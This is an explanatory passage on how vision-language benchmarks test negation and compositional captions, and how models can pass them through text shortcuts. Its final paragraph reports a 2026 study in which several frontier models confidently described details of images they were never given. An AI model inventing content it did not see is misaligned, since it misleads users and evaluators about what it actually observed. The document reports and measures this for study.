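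Two captions that differ only in "and" versus "or" cannot make a fair test. If the picture shows only a car, "a car or a bicycle" is true and "a car and a bicycle" is false. But whenever the "and" caption is true, the "or" caption is true as well, so no picture makes "and" the only correct choice. The items therefore cannot be balanced, and a blind model that always picks "or" scores 100%. A fair test needs two captions that can each be true while the other is false, such as "a car and a bicycle" and "a car but no bicycle".

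LogicBench, which Zhou and colleagues built, has a broader weakness. It contains 51,360 image-caption or video-caption pairs covering nine kinds of logical relation, including cause, condition and order in time. For the everyday photographs, the true captions come from existing collections, while five language models wrote the foils. Choosing among four captions, one version of CLIP was right for 38.6% of these photographs and humans were right for 96.3%.

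Two training experiments suggest that models can answer many LogicBench questions from the wording. In one, Zhou and colleagues trained CLIP only to recognise which logical relation a caption contains, a task that does not involve images. The model then found the right photograph for a COCO caption 0.02% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among 5,000 photographs, yet it answered 71.0% of the LogicBench questions about photographs correctly. In the other, they trained CLIP only to choose the true caption. It answered 91.3% of the same questions correctly but found the right COCO photograph only 0.16% of the time. High scores on LogicBench are therefore weak evidence that a model connects logical words to pictures.

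### NegBench

NegBench, a benchmark by Alhamoud and colleagues, has 79,239 items in 18 tasks that use photographs, videos, chest X-rays and generated images. In the multiple-choice tasks, a model chooses among four captions that describe an object as present, an object as absent, or one of each. A language model rewords the captions so that they don't all follow the same templates.

Most of the CLIP models that Alhamoud and colleagues tested scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The original CLIP did best, with 39% on the COCO photographs. Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Negation Through Affirmation*, repeated the test and separated CLIP's results by the kind of caption that was correct (in %):

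| Correct caption | COCO | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Affirms ("This image includes A") | 69.1 | 82.6 |
| Affirms and denies ("includes A but not B") | 39.3 | 59.0 |
| Only denies ("does not include B") | 6.8 | 3.3 |

The last row is far below chance because ignoring "not" leads to the wrong answer almost every time. Suppose a picture shows a dog but no cat. The caption "This image does not include a cat" is true, and "This image does not include a dog" is false. A model that only matches the objects mentioned to those in the picture picks the false caption, because it mentions the dog. Alhamoud and colleagues call this affirmation bias.

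Newer dual encoders have the same fault. SigLIP 2 scored 27.2% on the COCO questions in *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026), even though it is much better than CLIP at ordinary image search.

A model that reads all four options together can sometimes exclude two of them without the image. One question from NegBench has these options:

1. There is no person.
2. There is a person but no motorbike.
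3. There is a person.
4. There is no motorbike.

If option 2 were true, options 3 and 4 would be true too. If option 4 were true, either option 1 or option 3 would also be true, depending on whether there is a person. Since only one option can be correct, it must be 1 or 3, and a guess between them is right half the time. Dual encoders cannot reason like this because they score each caption separately, but generative models might. Some of NegBench's questions about generated images avoid this problem by offering all four combinations of two objects (both, only the first, only the second, and neither), exactly one of which is true of any picture.

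NegBench also has search tasks, in which the model must find an image that fits a caption such as "a beach with no people". Negation seems to do much less harm here. When Alhamoud and colleagues added a denial to COCO captions, the share of searches in which CLIP ranked the right image in its top five fell only from 54.8% to 48.0%. But a model can ignore the denial and lose little accuracy, because the rest of the caption still describes the right image, and few other images in the collection both fit that description and contain the denied object.

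The search scores have another fault, which Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*. Several COCO photographs fit a caption about a clean, empty kitchen with no person in sight, but NegBench accepts only one. Sammani and colleagues instead had a generative model, Qwen3-VL-32B, judge CLIP's first result for each search. That result was relevant in 47.2% of searches, and both relevant and free of the denied object in 40.3%. About 85% of the relevant results therefore lacked the denied object, probably because most photographs lack it anyway.

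### What "no", "and" and "or" do to a CLIP score

Alshehri and colleagues used CLIP to rank 5,000 COCO photographs twice for each kind of object, once by how well they matched a phrase such as "a dog" and once by how well they matched "no dog". The second ranking should be roughly the reverse of the first, but the two were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means an identical order and −1 a reversed one.

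The same paper also tested CLIP on pairs of photographs, one with the object and one without. Given "no dog", CLIP scored the photograph without a dog higher only 11.2% of the time. Five versions of CLIP with further training, most of them trained specifically on negation, did so between 9.3% and 19.0% of the time. Adding "no" therefore barely weakened CLIP's tendency to score pictures of dogs higher.

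"And" and "or" had just as little effect. Swapping one for the other gave rankings with a correlation of about 0.94, compared with 0.95 for trivial rewording. With "neither A nor B", the photographs containing neither object didn't have the highest average score for any pair of objects. With "A and B", the photographs containing both had the highest average score for only 60% of the pairs.

To find out why, Alshehri and colleagues split the vector of each caption into two parts. Let t_A and t_B be the vectors for "a cat" and "a dog", and t the vector for a caption that combines them. Then

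t = a t_A + b t_B + r

The first two terms are the concept part, the closest match to t that one can build from t_A and t_B. The remainder r is at right angles to both and contains whatever the logical word contributes beyond them. If v is the image vector and s_A and s_B are the image's scores for the two simple captions, the score for the combined caption is

v · t = a s_A + b s_B + v · r

For "and", "or" and "neither ... nor", the weights a and b were almost equal, so the concept part behaves like the mean of the two simple scores. It also usually determines the ranking, because r is usually too small to reverse it. Accordingly, scores for "A and B" correlated better with the mean of the simple scores (0.82) than with the lower of the two (0.74), although "and" requires the lower score.

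Suppose a search for "a cat and a dog" ranks pictures by the mean of their scores for "a cat" and "a dog". One picture scores 0.30 for "a cat" and 0.18 for "a dog", because it shows a large cat and no dog. A second picture shows both animals at a distance and scores 0.23 for each. The first picture has a mean of 0.24 and the second 0.23, so the picture without a dog ranks first. Ranking by the lower of each picture's two scores, 0.18 and 0.23, would give the right order.

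The remainder r is weak but not random. For "not", ranking the photographs by r alone placed a photograph without the object above one with it 68% of the time. When Alshehri and colleagues increased the weight of r in the full score, accuracy on negation rose from 12% to about 66%. This did not work for "neither ... nor", where r alone gave the right order only 17% of the time. It apparently represented the two objects as prominent, although the caption meant that they were absent. Rewording the captions as "not A and not B" made almost no difference.

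### Applying the logic outside the model

Since CLIP detects objects well, a program can do the logic instead. For "no dog", Alshehri and colleagues scored the photographs against "a dog", converted each score to a probability p and ranked the photographs by 1 − p. This method ranked a photograph without the object above one with it 88.7% of the time, compared with 11.2% before. The gain comes from reversing the ranking for "a dog", not from a better understanding of "no", so 88.7% measures how well CLIP can tell photographs with an object from those without it.

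In their full method, a language model first lists the objects in a caption and the logical words that connect them. A program then combines the objects' probabilities, using an average close to the lower value for "and" and one close to the higher value for "or". If a picture has probabilities of 0.9 for a car and 0.1 for a bicycle, the plain mean is 0.5. The method gives about 0.18 for "a car and a bicycle", 0.84 for "a car or a bicycle" and 0.9 for "a car but no bicycle". It then uses this result to adjust CLIP's original score, which preserves what CLIP detects about the rest of the scene.

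Alshehri and colleagues tested this on FACTOR-Bench, their own set of 1,100 items, each with one image and two captions. The table gives accuracy in %, with chance at 50%:

| | not A | neither A nor B | A but not B | A and B | A or B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 58.0 | 54.4 | 66.0 | 68.7 | 42.0 | 58.3 |
| CLIP, logic outside | 88.0 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 84.7 | 90.7 | 85.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | 59.7 | 55.2 | 68.8 | 76.7 | 74.0 | 65.0 |
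| SigLIP 2, logic outside | 92.7 | 88.8 | 86.4 | 89.3 | 98.7 | 90.7 |

CLIP's 58.0% on "not A" is not directly comparable to the earlier 11.2%, because the tasks differ. Here CLIP chooses between "a dog" and "no dog" for one picture. The negative caption is true in about half the items, so a model that always picks the same kind of caption scores about 50%.

The columns for "and" and "or" are less informative. As Alshehri and colleagues describe the items, the picture always shows one of the two objects, and the foil is always the caption with "and". The true caption names either the single object or the same two objects joined by "or". A blind model that avoids "and" would get all 300 of these items right. The program has the same bias on the "or" items, because its average for "or" can never be lower than its average for "and", whatever the picture shows. So its high scores on "or" are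 not evidence that it used the image.

The results on negation are more convincing, and so is the effect of object detection. The method applies logic outside the model, so it can only work with the objects that CLIP finds. It was right on 90.4% of the items when CLIP could detect both objects reliably, compared with 76.0% when CLIP had trouble with at least one.

### Can a single similarity score obey logic?

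Brody (2023), in *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning*, proves that no model like CLIP can follow logic perfectly. Brody requires a cosine similarity of exactly 1 for a true caption and exactly −1 for a simple caption that is false. The proof then needs only a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog:

1. "A cat or a dog" is true of both pictures, so both must have a similarity of 1 with its vector.
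2. A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, so both pictures point the same way as each other.
3. "A cat" is true of the first picture and false of the second, so its vector must point the same way as the first picture and the opposite way to the second.
4. This is impossible if the two pictures point the same way.

The proof is sound, but its requirement is much stricter than that of any foil test. A foil test requires only that true captions score higher than false ones, and Brody leaves open what happens when the scores need not be exact.

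A simple construction shows that a single score can satisfy this weaker requirement. Let the first number in every image vector be 1. Add one number for each kind of object, +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent. All image vectors then have the same length. The table gives a vector for each of five captions, with zeros for all other objects, and its product with four kinds of picture:

| Caption | First number, cat, dog | Both | Only cat | Only dog | Neither |
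|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cat and a dog | −1, 1, 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| a cat or a dog | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| no dog | 0, 0, −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| neither a cat nor a dog | −1, −1, −1 | −3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| a cat but no dog | −1, 1, −1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

The dot product is positive for every true caption and negative for every false one. Dividing by the lengths of the vectors to get the cosine does not change the signs. For the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO, 81 numbers are enough to cover all the types of caption in FACTOR-Bench. Captions such as "a cat or a dog but not both" would need further numbers for pairs of objects. But geometry alone does not explain why CLIP fails on "no dog".

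Training may explain it better. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Know-Thy-Not*, assume that image vectors record only the presence of things, so a picture without a dog has a dog component of zero. Take two pictures of a cat that differ only in that the second also contains a dog. For the caption "a cat without a dog", the scores differ by

score(cat only) − score(cat and dog) = −αβ

where α is the dog component of the second picture and β that of the caption. Since α is positive, the first picture wins only if β is negative. The pictures that match this caption contain no dogs, so drawing the caption's vector towards them gives β no reason to become negative. The best value is zero, at which both pictures score the same. The model has then learned to ignore the dog, but not to reject pictures that contain one.

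This argument leaves out half of CLIP's training, which pushes captions away from pictures that don't match them. If a batch contained a picture of a cat with a dog, the caption "a cat without a dog" could acquire a negative dog component. Kim and colleagues reply that such training tends to make models react to negative words in general instead of rejecting the particular object. They also claim that correcting the caption's vector after training can at best bring β to zero. That is true of the correction they discuss, which subtracts the dog component once, but subtracting it twice would make β negative and still leave the caption with a single vector.

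Their experiments are better evidence that ignoring an object is not enough. Their search test, COCO-Confusion, includes pictures containing both the wanted and the denied object. A CLIP model scored 63.2 on mean average precision, which is 100 when all the correct pictures come first. Removing the denied object from the caption's vector raised the score to 73.2. Detecting that object in each picture and subtracting a penalty raised it to 82.8.

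Kang and colleagues (2025) replaced the similarity score. According to Alshehri and colleagues, the method compares every image patch with every piece of the caption, and a small network turns the results into a score. In Pokhrel and colleagues' comparison, it reached 48.6% on NegBench's COCO questions, about nine points above CLIP. It reached only 6.6% when the correct caption was purely negative, so a richer comparison between image and text is evidently not enough by itself to handle negation.

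### Recovering negation from inside CLIP

Work from 2026 suggests that CLIP's text encoder represents negation even though the final score hardly reflects it. Sammani and colleagues used a language model to write negated versions of 4,000 COCO captions. They trained a linear classifier on the encoder's internal values to distinguish the original captions from the negated ones. In three CLIP models, the classifier was at least 99% accurate at the fourth layer. Alhamoud and colleagues had found that affirmative and negated captions overlapped in CLIP's final vectors, but they looked only at the two directions in which the vectors vary most, so they could have missed a smaller difference in another direction.

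The 99% result does not show that CLIP encodes what a caption negates, because a classifier that only detected words like "no" and "without" could do as well. Sammani and colleagues therefore tested whether the direction the classifier found was useful. Without retraining CLIP, they shifted the encoder's internal values along this direction at every layer and ran 900 short searches, such as one for a supermarket with a shopping cart but no cashier. The share of searches with a correct first result, as graded by Qwen3-VL-32B, rose from 44.9% to 54.3%. This is a modest gain, and nearly half of the first results were still wrong.

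Other methods gain more by treating the denied object separately. Pokhrel and colleagues use a small text model to split "a kitchen with no toaster" into "a kitchen" and "toaster". CLIP scores the picture against "a kitchen", and the method lowers that score if the picture shows signs of a toaster. For captions that only deny something, stronger signs of the object give a lower score. Without changing CLIP itself, the method raised its accuracy on NegBench's COCO questions from 39.3% to 70.3%, and from 6.8% to 68.1% when the correct caption was purely negative. PeakPatch, another 2026 method, corrects the score with a small network that reads CLIP's internal features. Pokhrel and colleagues list its accuracy as 74.3% overall and 63.2% on the purely negative captions.

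They raised their result to 78.7% by also comparing the objects mentioned in the four options, but this depends on the format of the test. With six or eight options, accuracy fell by about 9 to 16 points. Their approach also handles only statements that an object is absent. Finding a skier in a picture does not help with "a skier not looking at the camera", and finding a bowl does not show whether a piece of fruit is "not in a bowl".

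### Generative models

Generative models have an advantage because their language models were trained on a lot of text in which negation matters. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's image encoder, yet it answered 63.9% of LogicBench's questions about photographs correctly, compared with 36.9% for CLIP itself. Some of that gain may come from clues in LogicBench's wording, which a language model is well suited to use. Alhamoud and colleagues also found that LLaVA did much better than CLIP on NegBench.

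*NegVQA* (Zhang, Su et al., 2025) tested 20 generative models on questions instead of captions. The researchers used GPT-4o to negate existing questions about images, turning "Who wrote this book?" into "Who did not write this book?". Each of the 7,379 questions has two possible answers, and the negation makes the originally wrong answer correct. Qwen2-VL-72B, the best model, scored 92.2% on the original questions and 72.7% on the negated ones. Across all models, scores fell by an average of 29.7 points. Humans scored 89% on a sample of 100 negated questions, and most of their errors came from a lack of specialist knowledge.

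If a model overlooks "not", it gives the original answer, which is now wrong. Let a be its accuracy on the original questions and g the share of questions in which it takes "not" into account. If nothing else changes, then

accuracy on negated questions = g a + (1 − g)(1 − a)

Qwen2-VL-72B's results imply that g is about 0.77, so it overlooked the negation in roughly a quarter of the questions. The formula also explains why Zhang and colleagues found that, in some model families, accuracy on negated questions first fell and then rose as models got larger. If g is 0.3, raising a from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers accuracy on negated questions from 42% to 34%, because a model that recognises more but still overlooks "not" gives the wrong answer more often. Accuracy improves again once g is above one half.

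These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones. Newer models probably overlook "not" much less often, because they have become much better at reasoning in text. They can also first check whether the object is in the picture and then apply the negation. Sammani and colleagues use Qwen3-VL as a judge for only the first step. It checks whether the denied object is present, and their program applies the negation. Judges of three sizes scored their method between 53.7% and 54.3%, which suggests that the judges are consistent at finding objects but does not measure how well they understand "not".

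## When a score rises, what has improved?

CLIP's poor results on foil tests suggest an obvious remedy, which is to train it on foils. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this in 2022 with NegCLIP, a version of CLIP that they trained further on COCO photographs. A program made a foil from each caption by swapping words, and the foils joined the other photographs' captions as wrong answers in the batch. Zhang, Awal and Agrawal (2023), in *Contrasting intra-modal and ranking cross-modal hard negatives*, write the loss for an image I with true caption T as

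loss = −log [ exp s(I, T) / (Σ exp s(I, captions in the batch) + Σ exp s(I, foils)) ]

When training uses no foils, a bag-of-words model can give the true caption a probability close to 1. But it gives a foil with the same words the same score as the caption, so adding that foil keeps the probability from exceeding 1/2. The loss, which is the negative log of this probability, then cannot fall below log 2, or about 0.69. To do better, the model has to tell the two sentences apart, but it can do this without learning binding, by giving a lower score to any sentence that looks edited. Nothing in this training discourages that, because a foil is never the right caption for any image.

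Zhang and colleagues' own model, CE-CLIP, uses up to four foils per caption. One swaps two nouns, and the others replace an adjective, a verb or a noun with a word generated by a language model. CE-CLIP also adds two terms to the loss. The first pushes the caption's text vector away from those of its foils. The second requires the caption's similarity to the image to exceed each foil's by a margin that grows as the model improves.

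### The same training on old and new foils

In 2023, Hsieh and colleagues tested whether training on foils improves more than the ability to spot foils generated by programs. They ran the older foil-generating programs on COCO captions, the source of SugarCrepe's true captions, and compared accuracy on the resulting foils with accuracy on SugarCrepe's more natural ones. They also trained CLIP on one kind of older foil at a time. The table gives pairwise accuracy in %, and ordinary fine-tuning means further training on COCO without foils.

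| | Old: replace | Old: swap | Old: negation | SugarCrepe: replace | SugarCrepe: swap | SugarCrepe: add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 75.7 | 71.6 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 63.3 | 75.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.1 | 68.8 | 61.2 | 84.8 | 70.8 | 85.6 |
| With replacement foils | 94.5 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 | 74.9 | 90.2 |
| With swap foils | 82.9 | 94.5 | 77.6 | 85.5 | 76.2 | 86.6 |
| With negated foils | 77.2 | 68.9 | 99.5 | 85.0 | 70.3 | 85.8 |
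| Humans | 95.3 | 100 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 99.5 | 99.0 |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, training on replacement foils removed about three quarters of the errors on the old replacement test but less than a quarter of those on SugarCrepe's. It also raised accuracy by 21 points on the old swaps and 4 points on SugarCrepe's, although the model had not trained on swaps. A model that had learned binding should have improved substantially on both sets of swaps, so this one had probably learned, in large part, to recognise sentences that a program had altered.

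A model trained on negated foils scored 99.5% on the old negation test, slightly above the human score, but barely improved on SugarCrepe. SugarCrepe has no negation items, so it does not test whether the model understands "not". The 99.5% score does not establish this either, because the model could reach it just by rejecting captions with added negative words.

The second row of the table matters when researchers compare a new method with the original CLIP. The released NegCLIP model beats CLIP by 12.1 points on SugarCrepe's swaps and 12.2 on its additions, but ordinary fine-tuning alone accounts for 7.6 and 10.5 of those points. Some of the gain from fine-tuning may come from familiarity with the style of COCO captions, which also helped the text-only BlindCap models.

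### Captions that change but stay true

In an ordinary foil test, every edit makes the caption false. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, added hard positives, which are reworded captions that are still true of the image. Their test has 56,191 images, each with one foil from an older benchmark and one new hard positive, making 112,382 test captions. It has two parts:

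- **Replacements (27,443 images).** The foils come from VL-CheckList. If the caption is "cutting board next to pan", the foil says "far from" and the hard positive says "near".
- **Swaps (28,748 images).** The foils come from ARO's attribute task. The hard positive for "the crouched cat and the open door" is "the open door and the crouched cat".

A model passes an item only if it scores both true captions above the foil. Adding this requirement lowered CLIP's accuracy by 12.9 percentage points on average. Among models trained on foils, the largest drop was DAC-LLM's 38.7 points on the replacements. Humans scored about 99%.

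CLIP's drop is less meaningful than its size suggests, because adding a third caption lowers even a random scorer's accuracy. The scorer's chance of ranking the foil last falls from 50% to 33.3%, or 16.7 points. DAC-LLM's drop is much too large to explain this way.

Suppose a model lowers the score of every caption that looks edited and otherwise chooses at random. It always scores the original caption above the foil, so it gets 100% on an ordinary foil test. The hard positive also looks edited, so it outscores the foil only half the time. The model therefore passes 50% of the items on the stricter test, more than CLIP passes on the replacements.

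Comparing the hard positive directly with the foil would expose such a model. Kamath and colleagues do not list this result, but it follows from three figures that they do give. Let A be the share of items on which the original caption beats the foil, B the share on which both true captions do, and C the share on which the foil lands between them, which they call brittleness. Ignoring ties,

share on which the hard positive beats the foil = 2B + C − A

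These are the results for the replacements, in %:

| | Original beats foil (A) | Both beat foil (B) | Foil in between (C) | Hard positive beats foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary edit detector | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 23.2 | 55.2 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 52.1 | 21.5 | 57.1 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 40.1 | 50.3 |
| CLIP with foils | 73.9 | 55.7 | 21.0 | 58.5 |
| CLIP with foils and hard positives | 69.0 | 58.0 | 16.9 | 63.9 |
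| Chance | 50 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 50 |
| Humans | 97 | 97 | 0 | 97 |

DAC-LLM looks much like the edit detector, since it beats CLIP by 26 points on the original captions but scores at chance on the reworded ones. For a picture of brown grass, a DAC model scored "brown grass" at 0.152, "blue grass" at 0.143 and "chestnut grass" at 0.134, so it ranked the true rewording below the false caption. NegCLIP is a milder case because it keeps about a quarter of its gain over CLIP on the reworded captions.

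The gains carry over much better on the swaps, where the same calculation gives NegCLIP 68.9% for the hard positives and 70.9% for the originals. But many of ARO's foils are absurd, while a hard positive such as "the open door and the crouched cat" is as sensible as the original, so a model can pass many of these items on plausibility alone.

The last two CLIP models in the table come from Kamath and colleagues' own training experiment. For each of 591,753 COCO captions, the language model Llama 2 wrote a hard positive and an older program wrote a foil. Adding the hard positives lowered accuracy on the ordinary foil test from 73.9% to 69.0% but raised accuracy on the reworded captions from 58.5% to 63.9%. Someone who looked only at the ordinary test would have chosen the worse model. The benefit was also narrow, since training on swaps alone, with both foils and hard positives, gave a B of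 only 51.6% on the replacements.

### SugarCrepe++

*SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) applies the same pass rule to 4,757 of SugarCrepe's replacement and swap items. A language model wrote a second true caption for each, and two experts corrected the errors. The rewording is freer than in Kamath and colleagues' test. For example, "A tractor and two boats beside the water" becomes "Couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water". Only the first caption comes from COCO, so a model cannot pass just by recognising COCO's style.

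Pham and colleagues ran several models on both versions in 2026. The table also includes ImageNet, a standard test of naming the main object in a photograph, and C²LIP, their own method, which trains without foils. All figures are in %:

| | SugarCrepe: replace | SugarCrepe: swap | SugarCrepe++: replace | SugarCrepe++: swap | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50 | 50 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0.1 |
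| CLIP | 80.0 | 62.7 | 69.5 | 45.7 | 63.3 |
| NegCLIP | 85.0 | 75.3 | 69.1 | 53.4 | 55.7 |
| CE-CLIP | 87.0 | 74.9 | 56.5 | 34.3 | 40.4 |
| DAC-LLM | 89.5 | 74.6 | 53.7 | 32.2 | 51.1 |
| SigLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | 85.6 | 69.7 | 73.5 | 49.8 | 75.9 |
| C²LIP | 88.3 | 73.1 | 79.7 | 55.2 | 73.5 |

CE-CLIP and DAC-LLM beat CLIP by about 12 points on SugarCrepe's swaps, but on SugarCrepe++ they fall to chance while CLIP stays well above it. CE-CLIP's drop may be partly because its training loss pushes a caption's vector away from those of its edited versions, and every edit it saw in training made the caption false. NegCLIP keeps part of its advantage on swaps but loses all of it on replacements. All three are also worse than CLIP at recognising ordinary objects.

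SugarCrepe++ can also test the text encoder by itself, by checking whether the original caption and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the foil. CLIP passes 27.4% of the swap items, below the 33.3% expected by chance, because the foil shares almost all its words with the original caption and the paraphrase does not. NegCLIP passes 39.1% and C²LIP 44.2%. Dumpala and colleagues conclude that text encoders are the main bottleneck.

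### SCoDA: one detail alone and in a full caption

A model can fail a foil because it doesn't recognise the changed detail, or because it misses that detail among the others in the caption. SCoDA, the September 2026 benchmark from *Where Does Composition Break?*, separates these causes by making each replacement both in a full caption and in a short sentence. When the replacement changes an object, the short sentence mentions only that object. When it changes an attribute, the sentence also names the object it describes ("There is a dark brown sofa"), and when it changes a relation, the sentence names both objects. SCoDA has 24,600 full captions and 152,200 short sentences.

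Recognition is the share of short pairs that the model gets right, and the composed score is the share for the full captions. The integration gap is the proportion of recognition that the model loses in the full caption:

integration gap = 1 − composed score / recognition

If a model gets 80% of the short pairs right and 76% of the full ones, the gap is 5%. These are some of the results in %, with composed scores worked out from the other two measures:

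| | SugarCrepe | Recognition | Integration gap | Composed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 81.0 | 69.5 | 2.28 | 67.9 |
| NegCLIP | 85.0 | 72.8 | 3.02 | 70.6 |
| CE-CLIP | 87.0 | 72.6 | 3.72 | 69.9 |
| CLIP-CAE | 82.7 | 72.0 | 0.60 | 71.5 |
| MACCO | 84.7 | 70.8 | 0.43 | 70.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | 84.4 | 74.2 | 2.86 | 72.1 |
| Gemma3-12B | 91.3 | 86.1 | 1.75 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.7 | 89.8 | 0.18 | 89.7 |

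CE-CLIP gains the most over CLIP on SugarCrepe (5.9 points before rounding), but its integration gap widens from 2.28% to 3.72%. It recognises single details better than CLIP but keeps only part of that advantage on SCoDA's full captions, where it still beats CLIP by 2 points. CLIP-CAE, a 2024 method that trains CLIP to pay more attention to attributes and relations, gains only 1.6 points on SugarCrepe but 3.6 on SCoDA's full captions. Ranking the two methods by their SugarCrepe scores would therefore put them in the wrong order for full captions.

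The gap means little without the recognition score, because a model that guesses has a gap of zero. The formula also counts lucky guesses as recognition. If recognition is measured from the 50% chance level instead of from zero, CLIP loses about 8% of its recognition and CE-CLIP about 12%. Since SCoDA only replaces words, a small gap does not show that a model would notice if two attributes were swapped.

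The four generative models recognise 86% to 90% of primitives, with gaps between 0.18% and 1.75% that stay fairly stable as captions get longer. Most of their lead over CLIP already appears on the short sentences. CLIP gets about 30% of those wrong, and its error rate rises by less than two points on full captions.

Generative models may also need less training on foils. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* reports a Winoground group score of 54.8 for SCRAMBLe, a version of the generative model Molmo-7B tuned to prefer true captions to foils. The paper's own method, which adds structured reasoning without retraining, reached 66.0. But this method depends on a "sufficiently capable" base model, so some of the difference may come from the model.

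### Why longer captions are harder

To find out what makes long captions difficult, SCoDA also has 82,200 questions in which a model chooses between a true caption and four foils. All four foils change the same type of primitive. *Where Does Composition Break?* fits a linear equation to the results:

accuracy = constant + b₁ × objects + b₂ × attributes + b₃ × relations

It fits the equation separately for object, attribute and relation foils. Each coefficient estimates how much accuracy changes when the caption contains one more primitive of a given type. Adding attributes consistently lowered accuracy on attribute foils, and adding objects did the same for object foils. Adding primitives of another type usually had little effect and sometimes raised accuracy slightly. Generative models handled extra objects better than dual encoders did, but extra attributes still lowered their accuracy.

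Part of the effect may come from how the program builds the captions. It tends to add large, well-connected objects first, so later ones may be harder to see. That could lower accuracy on object foils even if the model had no trouble combining details. A second analysis avoids this problem by using only the text vectors of dual encoders. Adding primitives of the same type moved the caption and foil vectors closer together than adding primitives of other types did. The text encoder therefore probably contributes to the decline, at least in dual encoders.

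### Methods from 2026

C²LIP is the version of SigLIP that Pham and colleagues trained on short phrases. The training matches each phrase to the whole image and to the parts of the image most relevant to that phrase. The fairest comparison is with SigLIP after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. C²LIP beats it by 3.4 points on SugarCrepe's swaps and by 5.4 on those of SugarCrepe++, so the gain holds even when the model must also accept a second true caption. It loses only 2.4 points on ImageNet. The evidence for binding is weaker, because C²LIP scores 67.3% on SugarCrepe's swapped objects, against 65.3% for the fine-tuned SigLIP, while BlindCap, which sees only the text, reached 74.4% on the same type of foil. SCoDA's published results do not include C²LIP.

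MACCO, which Li, Huang and Tian (2026), in *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality*, introduced, also trains without made-up foils. It hides the words for attributes and relations in a caption and has the model fill them in with the help of the image. It also hides the matching regions of the image and has the model reconstruct them from the caption. Li and colleagues tested it on Kamath and colleagues' hard positives, with these results (in %):

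| | Replacements: original beats foil | Replacements: both beat foil | Swaps: original beats foil | Swaps: both beat foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | 62.3 | 48.3 | 63.9 | 48.4 |
| MACCO | 68.3 | 48.5 | 66.1 | 53.8 |

MACCO is strongly robust to rewording, as Li and colleagues say, but only on the swaps. On the replacements, its gain falls from 6 points to 0.2 once the model must also accept the reworded caption. SCoDA does better, with a small gap and a composed score 2.6 points above CLIP's.

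MACCO's largest gain, from 49.1% to 76.0%, is on ARO's word-order tasks, which a text-only model can almost solve. MACCO may have learned what normal sentences look like by filling in missing words. It averages 43.2% on WhatsUp and its two companion tests of spatial relations, where chance is 41.7%. NegCLIP and CE-CLIP score at most 44.4% there, even though all three models improve on relations in SugarCrepe.

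Other new methods keep the foils but change how the model learns from them. Im, Madhwal and Gupta (2026), in *Concrete Jungle*, point out that one foil has little influence in a large batch. The pressure to raise the true caption's score equals the combined pressure to lower all the others:

1 − p(caption) = p(foil) + Σ p(other captions)

With 1,024 original pairs in a batch, the foil accounted for less than 20% of the total, so Slipform artificially raises the foil's score in the loss to give it more weight. Its training also includes a generated image to match each foil, so a foil is false of one image and true of another. This removes the simple rule that edited captions are always false. Slipform improves on CLIP from 75.4% to 83.0% on SugarCrepe and from 59.4% to 66.2% on SugarCrepe++, while CE-CLIP falls to 47.7% on the latter. Generated images don't guarantee an improvement, though,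 since TripletCLIP, an earlier method that also uses them, scored 58.4%. Slipform's group score on Winoground is 7.75, compared with 7.50 for CLIP and 16.67 for chance.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-CLIP*, tackle the preference for natural sentences directly. For each caption and foil, they compute a margin:

margin(image) = s(image, caption) − s(image, foil)

Training then encourages a larger margin for the matching image than for an unrelated one. If a model lowers the score of every edited sentence by 0.05, both margins grow by 0.05 and the difference between them stays the same, so this part of the training does not reward that change. Wei and colleagues report that the method reduces reliance on language alone. But they also keep the usual training on foils, which still rewards a model for detecting edits, and the new term does not teach the model to accept a true caption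 in different words.

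## How can one check that an answer came from the image?

If a model that sees only the text can pass a test, the test can be passed without the images, but a vision-language model that passes may still have used them. To find out what a particular model uses, researchers change the image and see whether the answer changes, subtract the preference the model would have had without the image, or estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the answer.

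### Taking the image away

The simplest control is to repeat the test with a black image or none at all. Suppose a model picks the true caption for 85% of the items with the images and 75% without them. The 10-point difference can understate the images' influence, because they may correct some answers and spoil others. Anywhere from 10% to 40% of the answers may have changed, so the tester should compare them item by item. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model didn't use the image, since the image may have led it to the same answer it would have given without one. For this reason, *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats the comparison only as indirect evidence of what a model does when the image is present.

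Removing the image also shows whether a model notices that it is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about pictures, such as what type of fracture an X-ray showed, without the pictures. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described details of the missing pictures over 60% of the time, without any sign of doubt. The researchers call such answers mirages. When they added instructions of the kind that testers often use, most models gave mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

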